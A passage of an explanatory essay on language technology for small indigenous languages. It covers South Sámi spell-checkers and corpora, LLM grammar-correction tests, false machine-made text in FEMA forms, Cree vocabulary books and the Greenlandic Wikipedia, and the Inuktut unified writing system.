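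A spell-checker could clean up many of the spelling errors before training, but constructions borrowed from Norwegian and Swedish are harder to remove. To say "I have red trousers", South Sámi uses the verb "to be" with the owner in the genitive, *Mov leah rööpses måvhkah*, literally "mine are red trousers". Many people now write *Manne åtnam rööpses måvhkah*, "I own red trousers", which copies the Scandinavian "have". Most writers in the corpus learned South Sámi at school in a few hours a week, and much of the text is translation. A language model learns to produce whatever most often comes next, so it would offer the borrowed construction as normal South Sámi, and later models would learn from what it wrote.

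Languages often borrow constructions, and whether South Sámi should do so is for its speakers to decide. A model trained on web text would tend to favor the most frequent constructions before speakers had made that decision, so the team's objection is partly about who makes the choice. A developer could meet much of this objection by training a model first on whatever text exists and then on a smaller set that language experts have approved.

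The shortage of text rules out a language model trained on South Sámi alone, but not one that learns mostly from other languages. The team knew of no usable language model built on less text than the 2.7 billion words available in Icelandic. Only about one South Sámi speaker in ten writes the language, or some 50 people at most. If each wrote 1,000 words a day, they would need almost 150 years to produce that much text. The team itself, however, points to a translator from the University of Tartu in Estonia that needed only a fraction of the Icelandic total.

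The same translator can also distort meaning. In October 2023 the team gave it an English news story about a protest in Oslo against wind farms on Sámi reindeer land, which the Norwegian government had admitted were a human rights violation. In the South Sámi version, the government seemed to be accusing others of the violation. A bilingual reader would probably notice, but someone who published the translation without reading it would mislead people about who was responsible.

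### What trained models can do for Sámi

Other researchers at the same university have tried to build language models for North Sámi because they fear its speakers will otherwise miss out on the technology. In *Towards a More Inclusive AI*, Paul, Buckchash and colleagues (2024) collected about 22 million tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly from Giellatekno's public resources. They compared a model trained from scratch with one already trained on Finnish, a related language. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained from scratch scored 2,130, and the one already trained on Finnish scored 71.6.

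The model still wrote poor text. When the researchers gave it a sentence about the smell of dinner filling the kitchen, it continued with one about the Sámi Parliament's administration holding separate meetings with a ministry, probably because administrative documents and news make up more than half of the training text. *Family Matters* (2025) uses even smaller models, with Finnish and Estonian as the helper languages. It tests the models' grammar, a more direct measure than perplexity, on 2,536 pairs of North Sámi sentences, where one sentence in each pair is ungrammatical.

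The public part of the Tromsø team's Sámi corpus is mostly officialese because bureaucratic texts needed no agreements. The closed part contains copyrighted work by newspapers, publishers, broadcasters and individual writers, including every issue of the newspaper *Ávvir* since 1996. Most writers were happy to share their work as long as the team used it only to develop tools and did not publish it whole. The closed part would be much better for training a model that writes good Sámi. But a novelist who agreed to help with a spell-checker has not clearly agreed to help with a program that writes novels, so the team would need to ask writers again.

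The most direct comparison between rule-based tools and large language models is a small test of North Sámi error correction. Pirinen and Wiechetek (2025), in *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages*, gave 101 sentences to ChatGPT and to GramDivvun, their team's rule-based grammar checker. GramDivvun found 60 per cent of the errors, and 58 per cent of its corrections were right, compared with 13 and 17 per cent for ChatGPT. ChatGPT replaced "manuscripts" (*mánusiid*) with "children" (*mánáid*) in a sentence about consultants. When a writer had joined the words *dáinna lágiin* ("in this way"), it suggested *dáidnalaččat*, which is not a word. GramDivvun separated the words correctly, but in another sentence it changed the name Hijiri to Hiiri.

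This test is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 perform. The developers of one of the two tools ran it with a simple English prompt and did not say which version of ChatGPT they tested. They noted that the system had changed drastically before their paper came out in March 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on North Sámi.

False alarms still occur in other languages. For *M-GATE* (2026), linguists wrote sentences in several languages, including Finnish, and asked five models whether each was grammatical. Thirty-five per cent of the correct sentences were wrongly judged ungrammatical by at least two models. The rate should be lower in everyday writing, because the linguists designed the sentences to trip up the models. Even so, a learner who gets many false alarms will start to doubt correct Sámi, and Pirinen and Wiechetek consider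 a writer's confidence important to revitalisation.

Trained models look more promising for speech. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) tests 24 speech models on 12 languages that none of them officially supports, including Lule Sámi. Before further training, the models had average character error rates of 46 to 71 per cent. After further training on each language, the best model averaged 11.7 per cent, though the rate for Lule Sámi may be higher or lower. Dictation could be especially useful to older Sámi because, according to Moshagen, almost nobody born before 1975 learned to read and write their own language at school. A rule-based spell-checker could then correct the transcript.

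The Tromsø team is open to machine learning. It has tried a neural network on words that North Sámi writers wrongly split in two, and the network caught 98 per cent of the errors, more than the rules did. Pirinen and Wiechetek would like a language model to use the rule-based grammar the way chatbots already use a calculator. In *Indigenous rights in, over or to research?*, the slides for a November 2025 talk, Trosterud, Wiechetek and Kappfjell wrote that big technology companies have already taken the texts. They want researchers to concentrate on preventing harm and on using whatever benefits the models bring.

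### Who chose the South Sámi spelling

A rule-based checker enforces a written standard, and the South Sámi standard dates from the 1970s. Magga (1975) describes its origins in *Samisk språk og Samisk Språknemnds arbeid*. At the request of South Sámi people in Norway and Sweden, the linguists Knut Bergsland and Gustav Hasselbrink published a small reader in 1957, with a spelling similar to that of North Sámi. Bergsland later worked out a different spelling with Ella Holm Bull, a South Sámi teacher at the Sámi school in Snåsa, Norway. They replaced the special North Sámi letters with combinations that readers of Norwegian and Swedish already knew, such as *tj* for *č* and *sj* for *š*. Their schoolbook came out in 1974, and the Norwegian education ministry approved it.

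The Nordic Sámi Conference, a meeting of Sámi organisations from Norway, Sweden and Finland, had meanwhile elected a Sámi Language Committee as its highest authority on language. From 1974 each dialect group was to have one member from every country where people spoke its dialect, which gave South Sámi two of the nine seats. The committee recommended the new spelling in 1976, and the Norwegian ministry and the Swedish school board adopted it in 1978.

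This was a much better procedure than the one behind the Mapudungun alphabet in Windows. The speakers had asked for a spelling, one of their own teachers helped to design it, and a body elected by Sámi organisations approved it before the two governments did. Still, the seven other committee members could have outvoted the two from South Sámi, and the Ume and Pite dialects had no seats. Their speakers got official spellings of their own only in the 2010s.

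The South Sámi standard combines the Norwegian letter *æ* with the Swedish letter *ö*, but Valijärvi and Kahn note that publications from each country still tend to use that country's letters, *æ* and *ø* in Norway and *ä* and *ö* in Sweden. "Red book" is *rööpses gærja* in the standard, but someone in Norway might write *røøpses gærja* and someone in Sweden *rööpses gärja*.

The software defaults to the standard. Divvun's *Keyboard layouts for South Sámi* shows that the layout for Norway has *ö* on the key where Norwegians expect *ø*, and that typing *ø* takes an extra key. Writers in Sweden have a separate layout. The Norwegian default influences people just as the one in Windows did, but the developers based it on a Sámi decision, and anyone who disagrees can still type *ø*.

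Researchers have asked few users, but most of those seem content. In 2019 Valijärvi and Kahn surveyed 11 South Sámi readers and writers. Ten would change nothing about the spelling, and the eleventh wanted it closer to North Sámi. One respondent described the system as the result of many compromises and said that readers pronounce the words in their own dialect. The researchers recruited through Facebook and asked their questions in Swedish, so they probably heard mostly from people in Sweden who already like writing.

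### What the checkers do to dialects

Readers can pronounce a shared spelling in their own way, but this does not help when dialects use different words or grammar. The standard form for "I was not" is *im lim*, but some southern speakers say *eedtjem lih*. This form is rare in the text collection, but Kappfjell, who belongs to the South Sámi community, says it is frequent in speech. The grammar checker corrects it. The checker also corrects forms from the northern part of the area, so it does not simply favour one region. Te Hiku Media had an easier task with the northern Māori *wh*, which differs only in pronunciation.

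The checker also keeps to older rules that most writers no longer follow. South Sámi adjectives used to follow four patterns, but Kappfjell and Trosterud found that writers now use the same form before a noun and after "is" in 98.4 per cent of cases. Teachers and translators have said at professional meetings that they want to keep the older system, and the Sámi language authority has ruled on some of these points. Wiechetek and Kappfjell argue that children get too little teaching to learn the system without help, and that the strict teachers who once corrected everyone, such as Holm Bull, are dying out. They add that without reliable corrections, people become unsure and do not dare to write.

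This is a reasonable case for a strict checker, but teachers and translators are the people most likely to value the old grammar. An elder who types a southern form and sees the checker underline it is in the same position as the hill children in the hypothetical case, whose grandparents' words the software marked as mistakes.

The team can already treat dialect forms differently from mistakes. Moshagen explains that developers label each non-standard form in the source code, so that text-analysis software can recognise it while the spell-checker rejects it. With finer labels, a writer could switch on a southern setting or see dialect forms in a different colour. The main thing missing is a decision by the Sámi language authority to allow these forms in writing.

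Trosterud and colleagues think that researchers should explain the consequences of each choice and leave the decision to the people concerned. They also point out that the Sámi as a whole may be the wrong group to decide. A nursery that uses only South Sámi might be asked to admit North and Lule Sámi children. This would give more children a Sámi social life, but it would be bad for South Sámi, whose speakers are a small minority among the Sámi. Southern speakers of South Sámi could likewise object to the majority of South Sámi speakers deciding for them. A checker also has to accept forms or mark them as errors while people are still debating, and its choices tend to become the rule.

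### Whose hours

If about 50 people write South Sámi, then schools, publishers, translation offices and software developers all compete for their time. Trosterud and colleagues describe this as an ethical dilemma, which is most acute where the last fluent speakers are old and have few working hours left. They consider it bad practice to use those hours on questions that interest only theoretical linguists, on closed commercial courses, or on platforms that will soon be obsolete. They recommend having speakers tell or write stories, which record both the language and traditional life, or work on basic grammars and dictionaries.

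Annotation, which means marking and correcting errors in a text by hand, takes up much of this time. The team has annotated 33,222 words of South Sámi. If an expert annotates 200 words an hour, which is only a guess, that took about 166 hours. The same person could have taught a three-hour weekly class for 55 weeks, well over a school year. The class might have produced a few confident speakers, which no grammar checker will do. But the checker is available whenever anyone writes, including to people who live far from a South Sámi teacher. The team also tests every later version of the checker on the annotated text, and has used the checker to clean up texts so that another program can analyse their sentences.

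Writing grammar rules seems a better use of expert time than annotating text to train a model, as long as the rules work at least as well. Pirinen and Wiechetek ask whether a single North Sámi computational linguist should spend the working day writing rules, annotating errors or correcting a chatbot's answers. In 2025 they favoured writing rules but expected that this might change. Coding assistants have made the programming much easier, as the Hula project showed, but somebody who knows the language still has to judge the result. Rules in open code also remain available to later Sámi developers, whereas corrections to a commercial chatbot improve a product that its owner can change or withdraw.

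## False text in indigenous languages, from emergency forms to Wikipedia

A Sámi writer can reject a chatbot's bad correction. Published bad text does more lasting damage because many of its readers are learners who can't spot the errors. Three such cases became public between 2022 and 2025, involving US disaster forms in Alaska, vocabulary books on Amazon and the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia.

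### Disaster forms that nobody could read

The remains of Typhoon Merbok hit the west coast of Alaska in September 2022 and destroyed homes, fish camps and hunting gear. In the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta, about 10,000 people, at least half the population, learn Yugtun (also called Central Yup'ik) before English. Another 3,000 people further north speak Iñupiaq. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, hired Accent on Languages, a company in Berkeley, California, to translate its instructions for applying for aid into both languages.

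Schwing (2023), in *Lost in translation*, reported the result for KYUK, the delta's public radio station. Julia Jimmie, the station's translator, could not understand the Yugtun documents, and neither could readers elsewhere in the delta or speakers of Siberian Yup'ik. Gary Holton, a linguist who had spent 20 years documenting Alaska's languages, recognised whole phrases copied from the Rubtsova texts, a collection of language and folklore from the Russian Far East published in the Soviet Union in the 1940s. The translation of FEMA's news release rendered "State News Desk" as "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain". A passage about the Small Business Administration became one about drawing a line on the ice. At least one Iñupiaq document was in the syllabic script of Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic, and Inuktitut speakers in Canada could not understand it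 either.

The evidence points more towards copying by hand than machine translation. ChatGPT was not yet public in October 2022, when staff of Alaska's congressional delegation came across the Iñupiaq translation, and none of the reports mentions machine translation. It is still possible, because a translation system trained on very little text can repeat its training sentences whatever the input. Caroline Lee, the company's chief executive, declined to say how the errors had happened. She later wrote that she had overhauled how the company vets its translators and now required them to sign a code of ethics, which suggests that she blamed a person.

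A FEMA spokesman said he had been suspicious from the beginning because the Iñupiaq looked "hieroglyphic", but the agency still sent documents to at least two radio stations and two newspapers. A Yugtun reader would have found the fault within minutes from a single page. After the congressional staff complained, FEMA took the documents off its website and hired an Alaskan company.

FEMA told Schwing that it had paid $27,800, but according to Peninsula Clarion's *FEMA fires group for nonsensical Alaska Native translations*, Lee said the company would refund the $5,116 it had received. The company may have received only part of the fee by then, but nobody has publicly explained the difference. High Country News' *How Alaska Natives are underserved by emergency translation services* calls the refund the first in the agency's history.

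FEMA said in January 2023 that it no longer worked with Accent on Languages. But that October, Alaska Public Media's *FEMA under investigation after 'unintelligible' Merbok relief information was sent to Alaska* (2023) reported that a federal spending database showed nearly $480,000 in other FEMA contracts with the company since the previous September, though it was unclear how much FEMA had paid out. By then, the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights office had opened an investigation into whether FEMA had "systemic problems" in dealing with indigenous communities in Alaska. The outcome does not seem to be public.

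Nobody seems to have counted how many people missed out on aid because of the forms. FEMA says it did not distribute them widely, and many residents also read English. But successful applicants received about $7,600 on average, so a single household that gave up its claim would have lost more than the company refunded. The forms also caused offence. Sam Berlin, who presents a weekly Yugtun programme on KYUK, remembers when the federal government forbade Alaska Natives to speak their languages.

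### Cree vocabulary by an author nobody could find

In 2024 a series of vocabulary books for Plains Cree, Ojibwe, Blackfoot and other languages went on sale on Amazon. Their buyers, unlike the people who received the Alaskan forms, could not tell at once that the text was nonsense. The books had near-identical covers and cost 45 to 65 Canadian dollars. Each was supposedly by a lifelong teacher from the community concerned, such as "Thomas Bear" for Plains Cree.

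For *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, the Canadian indigenous broadcaster APTN News showed a sample of Bear's book on adjectives to Kevin Lewis, a Cree instructor from Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation. He saw the problem within seconds. The book gave *nikan*, "in the front", as the word for "all", and contained words he had never seen. He also said that Cree doesn't really have adjectives, since it mostly expresses such meanings with verbs. Cree teachers tend to know one another, and Lewis had never heard of Bear. The book's ISBN was not registered.

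In *AI*, Arppe (2024), a linguist at the University of Alberta whose laboratory makes Cree language tools, checked the opening entries of the companion books word by word. Of the eight most common "verbs", five were entirely wrong, two were loosely related to the right meaning and one was roughly acceptable. Three of the first seven nouns were entirely wrong. The book translated "time" as *amisk* ("beaver") and "thing" as *êkwa* ("and"). It translated "to get" as *mîcisow* ("he or she has a meal"), so the example sentence for "I get two medicines" comes closer to "I eat two medicines", with the wrong ending on the verb.

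Somebody seems to have made the books by listing the most common English words and putting a Cree-looking word beside each one. The eight verbs are "have", "do", "be", "know", "get", "go", "come" and "want", and the nouns begin with "time", "man" and "way" and later include "sir". The same method would explain a book of adjectives for a language that has none.

Arppe first feared that somebody had scraped his laboratory's dictionary, but found no sign of this. He then asked the free version of ChatGPT for common Cree words and got a similar mixture of real words, wrong meanings and strings that only look like Cree. ChatGPT translated *mīcisow* as "to eat", which is close, in one answer and as "good" in another from the same series. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT produced the books. APTN ran the introduction through three AI detectors, which all rated it as entirely machine-written, but such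 detectors are often wrong. Together, the evidence makes a language model the most likely explanation.

Amazon removed the adjectives book and several others after APTN asked about them, but a handful of similar titles stayed on sale. An Ojibwe series by "Noah Whitecloud" became unavailable, then returned under new listings. Amazon requires its self-publishing authors to disclose AI-generated text, but a seller who invents an author has little reason to comply. David Gerhard, a computer scientist at the University of Manitoba, told APTN that such sellers face few if any consequences. In March, CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026) reported new warnings about machine-made dictionaries and elders' teachings. In September, Rogelberg's *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (2026) reported on a study that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon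 that were at least half AI-generated.

### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, far more than most indigenous languages have. Anyone could edit the Greenlandic Wikipedia, yet only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades, according to the decision to close the site. A member of Wikimedia's Language Committee announced the decision on 12 September 2025, and *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces it. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had pasted in output from early experimental translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, and much of it was nonsense. A single active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete it.

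The committee cited the risk of harm to the language, the lack of real users and a "seemingly negative attitude" to the project in Greenland. The remaining articles were to go to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions, so Greenlanders could restart the site.

Closing the Greenlandic Wikipedia also removed one of the language's few places on a major website, and any learner who would have added good articles has lost an obvious place to put them. The procedure is open to question too, because "seemingly" is a weak basis for a statement about what a people wants. Outsiders had largely written the encyclopaedia, and an international committee closed it. But the alternative was to let strangers go on adding text faster than one volunteer could read it. English Wikipedia banned articles written by language models in March 2026 and has thousands of editors to enforce the ban. A similar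 ban would have meant little on the Greenlandic Wikipedia, which had one administrator.

Greenlandic was not an exception. Wiechetek and colleagues, the Sámi developers in Tromsø, cite a 2021 count by their team member Trond Trosterud, who found that only seven of the 45 Wikipedias in indigenous languages of the circumpolar north had native speakers among their authors. The other 38 were not necessarily full of errors, since a careful second-language speaker can write a good article, and the Greenlandic administrator was apparently that site's best defence. But with no native speakers writing, there were probably none checking the articles either. The count also predates chatbots, which have made it much easier to write an article in a language one doesn't know.

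### How an error becomes the norm

Bad text in a big language mostly misleads the people who read it. In a small language it can also change what later software produces, as follows:

1. Somebody generates text in the language with a weak translator or chatbot and posts it, perhaps as an encyclopaedia article.
2. A company that is building a new model copies text from the web. A program sorts the pages by language, usually from letter patterns and common words. A page of false Cree has Cree letter patterns and so passes as Cree.
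3. The company trains its model on the result, and a wrong word counts as much as a right one.
4. A learner, or someone writing another article, asks the new model for help and gets the wrong word, now with the apparent authority of a well-known product.
5. That person posts the answer, and the next company collects it.

False text on Wikipedia easily enters this loop because developers regard Wikipedia as clean text and nearly always include it in training data. Wiechetek and colleagues call it the "staple food" of language models. Closing the Greenlandic edition stops new articles, but it can't remove the old ones from collections that companies have already downloaded.

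False text affects smaller languages more because it makes up a larger share of their corpora. Suppose somebody uses a chatbot to post 400 articles of 500 words each, or 200,000 words. If the South Sámi corpus, which has about 2 million words, took in all the articles, one word in 11 would be false (200,000 out of 2,200,000). In the Icelandic corpus, which has 2.7 billion words, the same articles would make up about one word in 13,500.

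The effect on individual words can be much worse because generated articles tend to repeat themselves. Suppose a fairly rare word appears once in every 100,000 words of good text, and each of the 400 articles uses a wrong word in its place.

| | South Sámi | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| Words of real text | 2 million | 2.7 billion |
| Times the right word appears | 20 | 27,000 |
| Times the wrong word appears | 400 | 400 |
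| Share of cases that are wrong | 95% | 1.5% |

A model trained on the Icelandic text would almost always produce the right word, while one trained on the South Sámi text would learn that the wrong word is normal. A chatbot could write the 400 articles in an hour or two at most. Someone reading at 100 words a minute would need 33 hours just to read them, and very few people could read them well in South Sámi. Some of those readers would also find it hard to be sure what was correct, since the real text already contains many errors.

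The example assumes the worst at each step. Developers can filter out doubtful pages, and models that also learn from related languages are trained on other data too. Nobody seems to have measured the loop in an indigenous language. Wiechetek and colleagues point out that most research on the subject uses English, which has the most text, and argue that the danger must be greater for languages with less. That seems right, but any estimate of its size in practice is still a guess.

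With fairly little effort, a developer could partly guard against false text by running a rule-based spell-checker like the Tromsø ones over a page and rejecting the page if too many words fail. This would catch the invented words in the Cree books, but not *amisk* used for "time", because *amisk* is a real word meaning "beaver".

### Who pays for the mistakes

Most people who buy a book called *The Most Frequently Used Ojibwe Verbs* are beginners, often because nobody was able to pass the language on to them. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates Ojibwe language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought the book because she collects such resources. In *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, Becking quotes her fear that new learners would trust it and later become "hurt and discouraged" when they tried to use what they had learned. Learning a wrong word is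 worse than not learning one, because the learner has to discover the mistake and then unlearn it. Fluent speakers would notice the mistake quickly, but someone studying alone in a city might not find out for years.

False text also takes up the time of the few people able to spot errors. Jimmie checked FEMA's forms, Lewis and Arppe checked the Cree books, and one administrator checked a whole encyclopaedia. Each could have spent that time teaching or making something good. They also have to persuade the publisher. Arppe thought that to get the books withdrawn, linguists would have to show systematically, language by language, that the text was gibberish, and he suggested passing the results to Canada's Indigenous Languages Commissioner. He also found a book in the series for Norn, a language of Orkney and Shetland that died out long ago, so no speakers are left to complain about errors.

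False text earns little money relative to the harm it does. Bear's book had three reviews, all calling it a scam, and may have sold only a few copies. The seller could still profit, because making another book costs almost nothing and one template serves every language. Amazon earns something on each sale. Writers of real Cree and Ojibwe books lose some buyers and perhaps some trust, since a beginner who has been cheated once may hesitate to buy another book. Many of the people who filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia gained nothing, and some probably thought they were helping.

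McLeod-Shabogesic calls the books an attempt to "steal and exploit our words". Most of the words were invented, but "steal" still fits how the sellers worked, because they used a people's name and an invented elder's reputation to sell the books and gave that people no say. The FEMA case is closer to theft in the ordinary sense, because somebody took one people's stories and sold them as another's language.

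### Whether better models will solve the problem

Arppe tested a free chatbot in October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. If a chatbot wrote good Cree, the books would be useful, the encyclopaedia articles would be readable and the loop would pass on correct forms. On this view, false text in small languages is a temporary problem.

There is good evidence of progress in the larger indigenous languages. In *M-GATE*, an August 2026 test by the language company RWS, a model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three other models score how much of the meaning survived, from 0 (lost) to 1 (intact). A score of 0.50 roughly means that the main point got through but something important did not, and 0.75 that only detail or nuance was lost. On the 50 hardest sentences, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.50 in Quechua and 0.65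 in Guarani. The newer GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, scored 0.64 and 0.74. Models released since August probably do better.

Round-trip translation can overstate a model's accuracy because the same model translates in both directions, so its errors can cancel out. If a model always translated "time" into Cree as *amisk*, which means "beaver", and always translated *amisk* back as "time", its round trip would be perfect even though the Cree was wrong. The RWS team acknowledges that a faithful round trip doesn't guarantee a faithful intermediate translation.

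The test also leaves out the languages where false text does the most harm. To be included, a language needed an accepted standard, an institution that maintains it and a settled spelling. The lack of a settled spelling would be enough to exclude Lakota and Mapudungun. Quechua and Guarani, which have millions of speakers, barely qualified. Across the tested languages, translation quality closely tracked the amount of text each had on the web, so Cree and South Sámi would very likely score lower.

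*M-GATE* found much less progress in judging grammar. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of more than 50 models scored 0.36 on the paper's deliberately hard sentences. Overall, the models accepted ungrammatical sentences more often than they rejected grammatical ones. Developers therefore can't yet rely on a model to remove another model's mistakes from a corpus.

The results for smaller languages are weaker. *BYOL* (2026) tested several models on general-knowledge questions in English and Inuktitut, and accuracy fell by more than half in Inuktitut. Much of the lost accuracy returned when the researchers' own translation system first turned the questions into English, so the models had the knowledge but did not understand the language well. That system also beat Microsoft's commercial translator in both directions. The Nunavut legislature has published its debates in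 Inuktitut and English for decades, but most indigenous languages have nothing comparable, so few peoples could repeat this work. For Lakota, Wright and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Lance Robertson that found even the leading models could not translate reliably.

Better models can also make the remaining errors harder to find. Jimmie easily rejected a sentence about a dog and a curtain, but a form in fluent Yugtun with the wrong deadline would probably have gone out on the radio. A seller who invents authors also has no reason to pay for the best model. Better models should produce fewer errors per page but many more pages, and a larger share of the errors will get past a quick reading.

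Systems that combine a language model with written grammar rules may suit the smallest languages better. *Comparing LLM-Based Translation Approaches for Extremely Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested five ways of translating 150 English sentences, and a system of this kind did best overall. Typically, the language model breaks the English into simple statements, and the rules build each translated sentence from a word list that people have checked. If a word is missing from the list, the program can leave it in English, which even a beginner will notice.

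## One spelling for Inuktut

At least one of the disaster forms that FEMA sent to Iñupiaq speakers in Alaska was in Inuktitut syllabics, a script they don't use. Inuit in Canada have a milder version of this problem, because they write closely related dialects in several systems. In 2019 their national organisation, Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami (ITK), adopted a single writing system for all the dialects. Mapuche critics of Windows had complained that a state agency chose their alphabet. Some Inuit objected to the ITK system even though their own organisation had chosen it.

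### Syllabics, Roman letters and a typewriter

Inuktut is the name Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami (ITK) uses for all the Inuit dialects of Canada. About 70,000 Inuit live in Canada, most of them in the 51 communities of the Inuit homeland. According to ITK's guide for translators, *Inuktut Qaliujaaqpait and Translation* (2025), missionaries introduced most of the writing systems. Moravians brought Roman letters to Labrador in the 1790s. In the 1850s two Anglicans, John Horden and Edwin Watkins, adapted Cree syllabics for Inuktut, and from the 1870s Edmund Peck published biblical texts in the adapted script. Inuit in the eastern Arctic then taught the script to one another. Missionaries in the western Arctic introduced Roman letters again, with different spelling rules.

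The shape of a syllabic character gives the consonant and its direction gives the vowel, so ᔨ is *ji*, ᔪ is *ju* and ᔭ is *ja*. A small raised character stands for a consonant with no vowel after it. The word for "kayak" is ᖃᔭᖅ (*qa-ja-q*). The usual Roman spelling in most of Nunavut is *qajaq*, while western writers spell it *qayaq*. In both spellings, the middle consonant sounds like the *y* in "yes".

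ITK's online converter handles seven regional systems:

| Region | Dialects | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Inuvialuit Settlement Region (Northwest Territories) | Inuvialuktun | Roman |
| Nunavut | Inuinnaqtun, Inuktitut | Inuinnaqtun Roman, western syllabics, eastern syllabics, Roman of 1976 |
| Nunavik (northern Quebec) | Inuktitut | Syllabics |
| Nunatsiavut (northern Labrador) | Inuttitut | Roman |

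The Nunavut Roman system dates from an earlier attempt to standardise spelling. In 1976 the Inuit Cultural Institute, under Jose Kusugak, matched every syllabic character to a fixed set of Roman letters, and most of what is now Nunavut adopted both systems. Labrador and the Inuvialuit region standardised their own Roman spellings in the 1980s.

Office equipment also changed how Inuit wrote. The IBM Selectric typewriter held its characters on a small ball that could not fit all the syllabics, so Nunavik dropped the column for syllables ending in *ai* in the 1970s. After that, *pai* needed two characters (ᐸᐃ) instead of one (ᐯ). The column did not return until 2001, long after the typewriters had gone out of use.

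### How ITK chose Roman letters

Schools were the original reason for a single writing system. In 2011 a national Inuit education strategy recommended one so that regions could share teaching materials, and teachers and pupils could move between regions more easily. ITK set up a task group of language specialists from every region. According to NationTalk's *National Task Group to Make Recommendation on Unified Inuktut Writing System* (2015), the group consulted people in more than a dozen communities. Rogers reported in *ITK gears up for Iqaluit language summit* that these consultations showed that Inuit favoured Roman letters. A summit in Iqaluit, Nunavut's capital, recommended them in August 2015.

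The group also had to decide how far the spelling should reflect differences between dialects. Nunatsiaq News' *Inuit language task force moves toward standardizing written Inuktut* gives the example of the Inuvialuit, who say *ch* where people elsewhere say *ts*. Linguists mostly advised following majority usage, so that everyone would write *ts* and the Inuvialuit could still pronounce it *ch*. The group did not fully follow this advice, since the alphabet that ITK adopted can also write *ch*.

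ITK's board approved the result unanimously on 10 September 2019. The system is called Inuktut Qaliujaaqpait, and its letters need no accents or special characters. Long vowels are double letters, and an apostrophe marks a catch in the throat, as in the place name *Qamani'tuaq*. *Approval of the Proposed Inuktut Qaliujaaqpait Orthography* (Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, 2019) cites a test in which Inuit found it easier to read and write material from other regions, but does not describe the test.

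ITK could recommend the system but not impose it. Land claims organisations, language authorities and governments make their own decisions, and Nunavut's language authority has a legal mandate to standardise Inuktut there. The board called for separate plans to suit "the needs and wishes of each region". Bell's *National Inuit org approves new unified writing system* reported ITK's assurance that the new system would not replace syllabics or require anyone to change how they wrote.

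There are good practical reasons to use Roman letters. Most young Inuit in the syllabic regions already know them, and every phone can type them. Some dialects also have sounds with no standard syllabic symbol. In 2009 the Natsilik, in western Nunavut, introduced new characters for some of their sounds, but Unicode, the standard that lets devices exchange characters, did not include three of them until 2021. Until then, Roman letters were the better choice for texting those sounds. Type designers have worked on the problem by making better fonts for syllabics, as *Type for survival* (Novosedlik, 2023) describes.

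ITK's president, Natan Obed, put more weight on self-determination. He argued that colonisation had brought the existing systems and that the new one would be "created by Inuit for Inuit in Canada". This is a weak reason to prefer Roman letters, because missionaries brought those too, and Inuit have used, taught and altered syllabics for more than 150 years. It is a better argument that Inuit should choose the system, and Inuit organisations did choose this one.

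### Who loses by a shared system

The public objections come largely from 23 reader comments under Bell's report. Most are anonymous, so they show the range of views but not how many people held each one. One reader vowed to keep writing in syllabics instead of using the new system. Another replied that Englishmen had devised syllabics as well, and for a different people. A supporter pointed out that young people who had never learned syllabics would now be able to read Inuktitut books.

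One reader from Nunavik also complained that no one had ever approached their community, and two asked why Makivik, Nunavik's land claims organisation, had not consulted its members. Yet Makivik's president, Charlie Watt, had proposed the resolution. The task group seems to have visited fewer than half of the 51 communities, so both accounts may be accurate. Another reader objected that Inuit cannot vote for ITK's president. The board's voting members are the heads of the four regional organisations, which represent Inuit indirectly.

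Elders who read only syllabics would lose the most. ITK has promised that nobody has to change, so they could keep writing in syllabics, but they might not be able to read what others write. If a school in Nunavik switched to Roman schoolbooks, a grandmother could no longer read along with her grandchild.

ITK has a better answer to the fear of losing dialects, which is that the new system has no standard spelling or grammar rules. Writers use the letters for the sounds they say. ITK's own guide spells the stem meaning "represent" with an *r* in *kiggartuisunik* and a *q* in *kiggaqtuisuunguvut*.

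This freedom, however, weakens the case for shared schoolbooks. A Labrador pupil can sound out a Baffin Island textbook more easily in familiar letters, but the words and endings are still those of Baffin Island. One reader raised this objection, pointing to Greenland, which chose a single official dialect. The reader argued that one large print run is much cheaper than 20 small ones, and that young people without a common written Inuktut will use English with each other. The reader accepted that small dialects would probably die out under a single standard. ITK's compromise avoids that but gives up much of the saving on printing.

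The arrangement seems fair as long as it remains optional and schools and governments publish in both scripts. Publishing in both requires more paper and some proofreading, but the converter can do most of the conversion. The arrangement is harder to defend if a region uses the shared system as a reason to stop printing syllabics. The protection for regions would not help then, because the region itself would have made the decision. An elder would have to rely on her own regional leaders, much as speakers of a minority Sámi dialect depend on a language body in which others can outvote them.

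### Where the shared system stands

Adoption has been slow, partly because it is voluntary. In 2019 ITK planned to develop new curriculum materials in Qaliujaaqpait gradually and to use it in everything distributed nationally (Weber, 2019, *Inuit combine nine different scripts for writing Inuktitut into one*). Six years after the vote, ITK's guide still said that translators need not use the system without training and could write in a regional Roman spelling instead. The guide's sample texts appear in both Qaliujaaqpait and syllabics. By late 2026 no region seems to have made Qaliujaaqpait its main writing system, and nobody seems to have published how many schools or readers use it.

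Software has probably done more to spread the unified spelling. In October 2024 Google Translate added Inuktut in both scripts, and Google worked with ITK on a conversion tool based on the Qaliujaaqpait converter. ITK also advised Google on whether the translator made too many mistakes to release, according to Nunatsiaq News' *Google Translate adds Inuktut language to its online service*. Google admitted that the translator would still make many. Like the Standard Lakota Orthography on the iPhone, the spelling benefits from coming with a popular product, although Google Translate users can also choose syllabics.

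### A legislature's debates as training data

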